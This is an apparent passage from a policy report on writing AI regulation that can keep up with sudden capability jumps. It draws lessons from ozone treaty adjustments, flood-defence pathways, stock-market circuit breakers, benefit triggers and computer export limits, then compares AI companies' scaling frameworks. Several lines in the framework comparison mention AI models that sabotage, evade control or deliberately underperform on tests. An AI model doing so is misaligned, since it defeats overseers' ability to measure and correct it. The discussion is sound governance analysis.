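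The scientific side worked better. A 1993 Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles to earlier deaths and helped to justify the first limit on them in 1997. Industry groups disputed its findings. Congress then paid for a large research programme, and an independent institute reanalysed the original data and broadly confirmed the results. The agency later lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 12, and in 2024 to 9.

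The agency made that last change just over three years after it had decided to leave the limit at 12. A new administration had reopened the decision. A review can therefore move quickly when political leaders want it to, and its timing does not depend on the evidence alone.

The five missed deadlines make the record look worse than it is, because the old limits stayed in force while the agency was late, and citizens could sue to make it act. Few review clauses give outsiders that power. Lateness was also less dangerous than it would be for AI. Soot has not become more poisonous since 1977, though scientists have learned that it is more harmful than they had thought. An AI regulator who falls behind will have to learn about models that did not exist when the review began.

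### How the ozone treaty was tightened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how governments can build quick revision into a treaty. It restricts chemicals that destroy the layer of ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted, and nobody had firmly established the cause when countries signed the treaty two years later.

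They therefore agreed on moderate cuts and a way to change them. Industrial countries would freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halve it by 1998. Expert panels would assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years, starting in 1990. After each assessment, the countries could tighten the cuts through a procedure called adjustment.

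Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment can change the amount and timing of cuts for any chemical the treaty already lists, and can revise the official estimate of how much ozone it destroys. The secretariat must send the proposal to every member at least six months before the meeting. Members must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, this majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the listed chemicals. Since a change agreed in 1990, it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

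Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. Scientists had by then shown that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone over Antarctica, and the countries agreed to an adjustment that would end the use of CFCs by 2000. The adjustment took effect in March 1991. An amendment adopted at the same meeting, which covered further chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992.

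In November 1992 the countries met again and brought the end date for CFCs in industrial countries forward to 1996. In just over five years, two revisions had turned a target of a 50% cut by 1998 into a complete phase-out two years sooner. Several more adjustments followed, including one in 2007 that sped up the phase-out of a group of replacement chemicals. In practice countries agreed by consensus, but they knew a vote was possible, so one government could not expect to block a change indefinitely. The cyber information-sharing act has no similar protection against a single determined opponent.

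The procedure benefited from conditions that AI regulators may not have. Relatively few companies made CFCs, substitutes arrived faster than many had feared, and a fund paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air without relying on government reports. In 2018 such measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect an unreleased AI model.

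Adjustment also could not cover chemicals that the treaty did not list. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries needed an amendment to add them. Some governments proposed one in 2009, the members agreed to it in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. An AI rule that let a regulator quickly lower the listed thresholds but not add a new kind of ability would have the same weakness when an unforeseen capability appeared.

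Even the quick procedure was slow compared with recent AI progress. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, it would double more than twice in the eight months the London adjustment took to become binding. Those eight months exclude the expert assessment and the six months' notice before the meeting.

### Plans with several routes

Flood planners face a similar problem but have more time. They do not know how fast the sea will rise, and large defences take decades to build. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues in the Netherlands published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways and tested it on the Dutch Rhine delta. Planners first work out the conditions under which each defence would stop being good enough. They then draw the options that could follow it as routes on a kind of metro map. The resulting plan covers what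 to build now, what to prepare, and which later choices to keep open.

Each route has signposts, which are the measurements that people must watch, and triggers, the levels that call for a decision. Suppose a sea wall works until the water has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during construction, so planners must decide when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year they must decide at 30. In general

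trigger level = failure level − speed × building time.

As with a safety buffer for AI, a fixed trigger comes too late if the pace increases.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government adopted in 2012, applies this approach to London and the land downstream. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates finished in the early 1980s, protects much of the city from storm surges. The planners listed options for different amounts of sea-level rise, including improving the barrier and building a new one, instead of choosing its replacement at once. They asked local authorities to reserve land that the works might need, and set up regular reviews of ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and housebuilding.

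In response, the Environment Agency revised the plan after a ten-year review, bringing forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to choose the main option for the end of the century by about 2040 and to have it working by 2070. This is a good example of adaptive regulation in McCray and colleagues' strict sense, but the sea has not yet risen enough to require the most expensive decision.

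Some of the method applies to AI. Reserving land costs little compared with building a barrier, and without that land a later government might have nowhere to build. A government could similarly recruit experts, build a secure testing laboratory and pass a law allowing it to delay an AI release before it knew whether it would need them. Winter and Bullock warn that these take years to create, so it makes sense to start early.

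The triggers are harder to copy because they rely on decades of notice, which a level jump in AI would not give.

### Why a calendar suits drift better than a jump

Sunset clauses and adaptive regulation have different strengths on the five tests of a rule that must survive a jump.

| | Sunset clause | Adaptive regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone notice in time? | Not unless the law also pays for monitoring | Yes, for whatever the agency monitors |
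| Does the response come in time? | Not before the expiry date, unless legislators act early | At the next review, which may be late |
| Does it cover what nobody forecast? | Legislators can rewrite anything, but often just extend the date | Only within the powers the agency already has |
| Does it hold under pressure? | One opponent may be able to block renewal | The old rule holds, but officials can delay a stricter one |
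| Can the authorities undo a false alarm? | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes, after another review |

Sunset clauses do best on the last test. If a government restricts AI because of a jump that turns out to be a data error, an expiry date removes the restriction even if nobody wants to admit the mistake. This is Gersen's argument about overreaction. But an expiry date removes justified restrictions just as easily. Adaptive regulation does better on the first test and is safer when politicians are deadlocked.

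Both designs usually depend on a fixed schedule, which works better when change is slow. Suppose AI ability moves 2 units a year beyond the level a rule was written for, and each review brings the rule fully up to date. With a review every five years, the gap grows to 10 units before each review and averages 5. Annual reviews would keep it to 2 units at most. If progress triples in speed, the largest gap also triples, but more frequent reviews can reduce it again.

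Now suppose that ability jumps by 40 units in a day. The gap is immediately 40 units, whether reviews take place every year or every ten. More frequent reviews only shorten the wait for the next review. If the jump is equally likely to come at any time, that wait averages two and a half years with five-year reviews and six months with annual ones. The agency then needs time to write and adopt the new rule.

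Very frequent reviews are also hard to run well. States in the Common Cause survey typically started planning 18 months before an agency's closing date, so annual reviews of that kind would overlap. The cyber information-sharing act had several deadlines in little more than a year, and legislators spent that time arguing about renewal. Officials who face a review every few months may start to treat it as a formality and renew laws routinely.

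A legislature can schedule reviews at moderate intervals to deal with gradual change, and let the agency or an outside body call an early review when something unexpected happens. Someone still has to judge whether the event is serious enough to justify an early review, and a company or minister who dislikes the review's likely result will argue that it is not. The legislature could prevent that argument by naming the event in the law in advance, but the event would then be a trigger.

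## Automatic triggers in use: stock markets, unemployment benefits and computer exports

The United States has tied trading halts on its stock markets, the length of unemployment benefits and the licensing of computer exports to numerical thresholds. These triggers have been in use long enough to show how often they took effect when their designers would have wanted them to. Officials had to fix all three, usually several times.

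### Stock market halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 23%. By the middle of the next day some exchanges were suspending trading without a common plan. A presidential task force concluded that designing halts in advance was better than depending on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The exchanges adopted such a rule in October 1988. If the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12%) below the previous day's close, all trading would stop for an hour, and a fall of 400 points (19%) would stop it for two. The officials who recommended the rule expected quarterly reviews to keep the levels near those percentages, but the exchanges changed neither level for more than eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges then shortened the halts and,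 in 1997, raised the levels to 350 and 550 points.

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, stopping it for half an hour at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%. The loss reached 550 points 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market early. Under the original 12% threshold, even the first halt would have required a fall of about 925 points.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, interviewed the most active firms afterwards. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) reports that all of them thought the first level was too low. The Dow had fallen at least that far on 11 other days since 1945. Most firms waited out the half-hour. The index regained 4.7% the next day.

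In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the fixed numbers of points with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, converted into points every quarter. They also decided that a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not stop trading, so that the market could close normally. The 10% and 20% levels were meant for extraordinary events. The SEC calculated that since 1915 only the crashes of 1929 and 1987 would have reached them.

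Twelve years later, the new rule looked too permissive. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9% and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The rule did not halt trading because the fall was just short of 10%, and it came so late in the day that even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt. *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), an article by the stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better.

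In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, which the exchanges calculate daily from the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day (JD Supra, *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020). The S&P 500 was down by more than 8% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so the same fall would now cause a halt.

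Stock exchanges raised the trigger levels after a needless trading halt and lowered them after the rule failed to halt trading when it should have. They could correct the rule because everyone knew within minutes what had happened, and neither mistake was catastrophic.

The revised rule then went unused until March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States and the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days. Market-wide halts had happened on only one earlier day, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020). A trigger for rare events can therefore go unused for years and then take effect several times in a fortnight, leaving little time to fix it if it works badly.

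### Does a nearby halt speed up selling?

Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, and so push prices down to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

At the start of 2016, China's stock market regulator introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the regulator said the rule had done more harm than good, and analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors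 unable to sell until the next day.

The regulator could have anticipated part of the problem by testing the rule against past prices before it took effect. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, noted that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

The American evidence for a magnet effect is more mixed. On 27 October 1997, shares in the S&P 500 fell by about 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% between the two halts. Nearly all the firms the SEC interviewed said that the second level, which would end trading for the day, had strongly attracted prices. The SEC's staff were more cautious, because a frightened market might have fallen just as fast without the rule. They also had some evidence against a magnet effect at the first level, since the Dow came within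 seven points of it at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points.

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect in a model that compares the same market with and without a halt rule. An MIT Sloan article on their work reports that having the rule generally lowers share prices. The model shows how a halt rule could cause harm even on days when trading isn't halted, but not how large the harm is in practice.

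Studies of March 2020 are more favourable to halts. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

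These results may differ because traders have much more reason to rush when the next level is close and would lock them in overnight than when they face a 15-minute pause and the next level is six percentage points away. However, only a handful of halts have occurred, and traders may have been more frightened on some days than on others. If the first explanation is right, an AI company that expects its next test to bring a long pause has a similar reason to hurry a release or a training run. A short, predictable pause would give it less reason to rush.

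### Unemployment benefits and a drifting indicator

American states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to about six months. Under a permanent programme that Congress created in 1970, workers can get extra weeks, usually up to 13, when unemployment in their state is high and rising. The state and the federal government normally split the cost.

The standard trigger is based on the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. Officials can calculate it quickly because benefit offices count claims every week. But it leaves out unemployed people who don't claim or who have used up their regular benefits. A long recession can therefore push the rate down just as more people need the extra weeks of benefits.

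In the early 1980s the insured unemployment rate fell far behind the total rate because a smaller share of unemployed people were receiving benefits. If half of unemployed people claim benefits, an insured rate of 4% corresponds to total unemployment of roughly 8%. If only a third claim, total unemployment has to reach 12% before the insured rate reaches 4%, even though the rule is the same.

In 1981 Congress also raised the states' trigger from 4% to 5%, which in this simplified example requires total unemployment of 15%. It abolished a national trigger that had extended benefits everywhere at once. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that only four states met the trigger in the recession of the early 1990s. That number doesn't separate how much of the failure came from drift and how much from the deliberate increase, but each made the other worse.

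Congress responded with an emergency extension, as it had in earlier recessions. A Congressional Research Service history (2002) covers four such programmes between the creation of the automatic programme and the early 1990s. Legislators were still deciding under pressure whether to extend benefits, although the trigger was meant to let them settle that in advance.

In 1992 Congress let states adopt an additional trigger for extended unemployment benefits, a total unemployment rate of 6.5%. *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a study by Corson and Rangarajan for the Department of Labor, found that triggers of this kind reached substantially more of the people who had used up their regular benefits. Only eight states had adopted the new trigger by early 2002. It started extended benefits in three of them, Washington, Oregon and Alaska, in the recession that began in 2001. No other state started extended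 benefits in that recession.

Cost probably explains much of the reluctance, since a state that chose the more sensitive indicator would have to pay for half of the extra benefits. When the federal government temporarily covered the whole cost from 2009, many more states adopted the trigger, often only for as long as the federal funding lasted. An AI company that chooses its own tests has a similar incentive to prefer an indicator that rarely requires it to act.

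The standard trigger also requires the insured rate to be at least 20% above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. This stops extended benefits from becoming permanent in places where unemployment is always high. But suppose a state's rate rises from 4% to 6% and stays there. In the first year it is 50% above the average for the previous two years, and in the second it is exactly 20% above. By the third year it is no higher than the average, so the extra benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen.

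A rule that compared AI progress with its recent trend would behave the same way during a rate change. After two years of rapid progress, the trend would also be rapid, so another year at the same pace would no longer look unusual. Regulators could avoid this by comparing new results with a fixed earlier period, but they would then have to decide when that period had become irrelevant.

### Computer exports and a limit that kept moving

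The US government has long restricted exports of powerful computers because foreign engineers could use them to design nuclear weapons and other military equipment. In the 1990s it required an export licence for computers above a set performance level, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces changes to that level up to 2002. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), which runs the controls, gives the level announced that year.

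| Date | Performance limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

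The figures from 1996 onward are for sales to countries such as Russia, China and India. Until August 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers in those countries, and the limit for military buyers was lower.

If the limit had stayed at its 1996 level, many new desktop computers would have needed a licence by 2004, when most performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

Congress worried that the limits were rising too easily, especially after American computers turned up at weapons laboratories in Russia and China. A law passed in November 1997 required companies to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and gave officials ten days to object. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* quotes William Reinsch, the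 official in charge of export controls, as saying that the provision's "absurdity" would soon be obvious.

In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the government had classified as a weapon. President Clinton had already raised the threshold for export controls, but according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the change did not take effect until January 2000. The advertisement exaggerated, since Apple could give notice and go ahead with a sale if nobody objected.

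In October 2000 Congress cut the wait before a new notification level could take effect to 60 days, but a pending change still had to follow the old timetable. Clinton had reported a new level of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. A level of 85,000 MTOPS replaced it 22 days later.

An automatic adjustment like the one the stock exchanges had adopted in 1998 would have avoided these delays. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the Department of Defense refused to accept one during the 1999 review. The department's position is defensible. A trading halt is meant to catch falls that are large compared with current prices, so its level should move with prices. However, the computing power needed to design a particular weapon does not increase because desktop computers get faster. An export limit that rises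 with the market stays practical to enforce, but it allows the export of computers that can be used to design more and more of the weapons it was meant to guard against.

This happened even without automatic adjustment. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Department of Defense's computing needs. Defence officials told GAO that they had based the level on the market and what the government thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

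The market forecast was also wrong. The government had justified the new limit by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002, making performance near 190,000 MTOPS widely available. The prediction came from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making such a machine. The Department of Commerce insisted its review had been thorough, but it had not done the formal study of foreign suppliers that its own regulations provided for. A regulator that lets AI companies forecast when a threshold will become outdated could repeat this mistake.

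### How buyers got around the metric

The export limit applied to each computer separately, but buyers could connect many ordinary computers and divide a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build such clusters, which reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One was at a research centre in India, a country the limit was meant to cover.

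The controls still had some use despite clusters. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software would otherwise do. A Department of Defense analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The Department of State thought the difference mattered less, and argued that clusters had made effective control impossible. Either way, a government looking only at licence applications would have underestimated the computing power its rivals could assemble.

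MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as how quickly the machine could retrieve data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, experts found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

Researchers at Stanford had already criticised the measure in a 1995 study for the government, but officials did not replace it until 2006. In 2002 the Department of Commerce told GAO that it could not do so without a change in the law. Yet in February 2006 President Bush used the same section of the law to set a limit in a new unit, weighted teraflops, although Congress had not removed the old one. The section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, still contains the limit of 2,000 MTOPS. The legal obstacle may have been smaller than the department believed, but the wording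 had given officials a reason to wait. A legislature can reduce the risk of such a delay by describing the danger in the statute and leaving the unit and the number to the regulator.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new formula into effect that April. The revisions continued, and President Obama later raised the limit from 0.75 to 3 weighted teraflops. By 2000, Commerce's advisers had examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and GAO found that none would solve the problem of clusters.

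### Why AI capability is harder to watch

Share prices are available continuously, benefit offices count claims every week, and a manufacturer could calculate a computer's MTOPS before selling it. Developers can also calculate in advance whether a model will cross the compute thresholds in AI laws, but nobody can determine the model's abilities from its design. Someone has to test the finished model, and different tests give different results.

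Continuous measurement also lets an exchange respond partway through a fall. Prices usually fall 7% before they fall 13%, so a halt at 7% gives people time before a larger fall. A level jump in AI capability can happen between two tests and pass every level, however many there are.

Stock market regulators also have long records of past data, which AI regulators mostly lack. The SEC could check its proposed trigger levels against more than 80 years of share prices, and China's regulator could have run a similar check. Many AI tests are only a few years old, and models quickly reach the top scores on them. An AI regulator choosing a trigger level today often can't tell whether it would have caused one false alarm or 20.

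False alarms would also be more expensive for AI than for stock markets. A needless 15-minute trading halt costs investors little, but holding back an AI model for three months could cost its developer a lot of money and let a competitor overtake it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue for a high trigger level, and to argue for raising it when a model gets close.

AI companies also have more influence over the measurement than a trader has over the S&P 500. An AI company usually decides when to run a test, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, and how to interpret an ambiguous result. By contrast, when trading was halted on 27 October 1997, nobody could dispute that the Dow had fallen by 350 points, even though nearly everyone thought the halt was a mistake.

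## How AI companies wrote their capability thresholds

AI companies started writing triggers for their own models in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, building on a proposal from METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By that autumn, 16 companies had announced they would write such a policy. No law required this at the time, so each company chose its own indicator, level and response.

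### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explained it in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper. His main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, an ability he calls a tripwire. If a model has this ability, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. The company must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

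People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain an ability can still agree on a promise to add safeguards if it does. Those who expect the ability soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the company to do little more than run tests. The promise also gives a company a reason to start hiring security staff before it needs them.

Telling whether a model has reached the tripwire is much harder. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can allow that. Researchers can substitute a harmless germ, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use quick tasks that are easier than the real one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably couldn't guide a weapon-maker, but one that does well might or might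 not be able to, so the tests stop being informative just as models become worrying. Karnofsky proposes a safety buffer as a partial remedy.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company revised in February and September 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
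|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, models that evade control |
| A typical threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making a catastrophic weapon | Meaningful help for such people in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enough help for attackers with modest resources to cause severe extra harm |
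| When tests are due | No fixed interval, but a Risk Report every three to six months | Before each major release, and earlier if forecasts justify it | Regularly, with early-warning tests |
| What must follow | The company's own planned safeguards | Safeguards before release at the High level, a halt to development at the Critical level | A response plan, and a written safety argument before general release |
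| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A company governance body |
| Main exception | Promises to delay depend on rivals | Safeguards can be weaker if a rival's are | The company may wait for others to adopt similar rules |

The companies' lists of dangers differ. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which its 2025 policy put on a watch list instead. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. A model whose main new skill was tricking employees over the telephone, as in the invented case at the start, might fall under only one of the three frameworks.

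OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that this limits the framework to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. A capability that nobody forecast fails those criteria almost by definition. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of abilities that it studies without setting thresholds, including working for long periods without human direction and deliberately underperforming on tests. It also promises to run new tests on any minor update that proves unexpectedly capable. These tests should catch a jump in a danger OpenAI already tracks, but not a new kind of danger.

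The required responses are vague too. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a model at the High level, and a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the company for generally not specifying how sure it has to be. Google DeepMind's first version did not match particular safeguards to particular thresholds. Such wording lets a company adapt its response to a surprise, but it also lets the company decide afterward how much its promise requires.

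### A buffer of a factor of six

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a safety buffer that put the warning level a factor of six below the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a developer using older methods would need to train an equally good model, so a technique that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months, to catch improvements made to a model after its main training.

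Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the warning level is therefore 100. If the model is just below 100 at one test, the next test is due before it reaches 400. That test triggers the warning while the model is still below 600. Training can continue during the test because effective compute has to grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. If the warning proved justified, Anthropic would pause training until the stricter safeguards were ready.

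Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that pace, compute takes almost ten months to grow by a factor of six, and about 2.2 months to grow by the final factor of 1.5. If progress doubled in speed, that 2.2-month buffer would shrink to 1.1 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states that testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month. On these figures, the buffer would still be just long enough.

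A level jump was a bigger problem, because one new technique worth more than a factor of six would take a model from below the warning level to beyond the dangerous one before anyone tested it. At ninefold growth a year, such a jump equals about ten months of progress. If the model had already grown almost fourfold since its last test, a jump equal to little more than two months of progress would be enough. Both jumps are far smaller than the 2007 jump in chess programs.

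The first version of Anthropic's policy included instructions for such an accident. Staff would immediately lock access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. The company would then investigate and change the policy, for instance by testing more often.

The choice of indicator weakened the buffer further. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text. OpenAI's later figures illustrate that this error hardly reflects what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A model could therefore become much better at a dangerous task without its measured effective compute rising fourfold, leaving the three-month interval as the only safeguard.

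Anthropic removed the factor of six in version 2 (October 2024) because the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it had finished the latest round of tests three days late. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. This reasoning is worrying because the buffer was meant to protect against overshooting a threshold, and the company excused the lack of one by assuming that abilities would not jump.

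Version 2 kept the fourfold rule but extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because the frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough tests. At its recent pace of growth, the AI time horizon that METR measures would more than triple in six months.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a new default. It would treat a model as having reached a threshold unless staff could show that the model was unlikely to reach it before the next round of tests "absent surprising advances" in techniques for improving finished models. This is a good default when test results are unclear. But it let staff leave surprising advances out of their argument, and a level jump would be such an advance.

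Version 3 has no fourfold rule. Anthropic must analyse the risks of a new public model if it is significantly more capable than the models the company has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. It may make that decision some time after staff begin using the model.

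Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or take another step, such as creating a more precise early-warning test. A more precise test is sensible after a false alarm, but allowing it as an alternative also gives managers a reason to order more tests when they should pause.

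OpenAI has no numerical buffer. It promises to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and its High level gives some warning of the Critical level above it. It also has a trigger based on the rate of progress. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before a model meets this trigger. OpenAI pairs the trigger with an earlier sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, but has to decide how to recognise such an agent.

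### An alarm that nobody could confirm

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and required much stronger protection against misuse and theft.

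Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its policy. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards and that it had introduced them at a reasonable cost.

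This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic had described the danger and the response 20 months earlier, and it put the response in place without waiting for proof of danger. However, the account comes from the company itself, which made the standard easier to meet eight days before activating it. It stopped requiring protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model weights, reasoning that few people had such access and that large numbers of users getting past the safeguards posed a greater danger. That may well be right, but a commitment is weaker than its original wording suggests if the company can change a requirement just before meeting it.

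By February 2026, Anthropic had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky's paper gives reason to expect this problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

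Anthropic could deal with this uncertainty by adding safeguards to its own models, but it had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could show the evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act too. "We cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking a whole industry to accept expensive restrictions.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic concluded that it might not be able to meet its higher safety levels alone. One of its examples was a security standard that the research organisation RAND proposed for stopping the most capable government hackers. RAND described this as "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

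Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise governments on detecting the threat. The company hopes to follow the industry recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

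Anthropic does promise to publish more. Every three to six months, it must release a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, how well the safeguards work, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if its own contribution is small compared with that of competitors' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Outside experts must review any report that has important parts redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold.

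Anthropic's promise to stop is now in an appendix about competitors, and applies only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold or soon will. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

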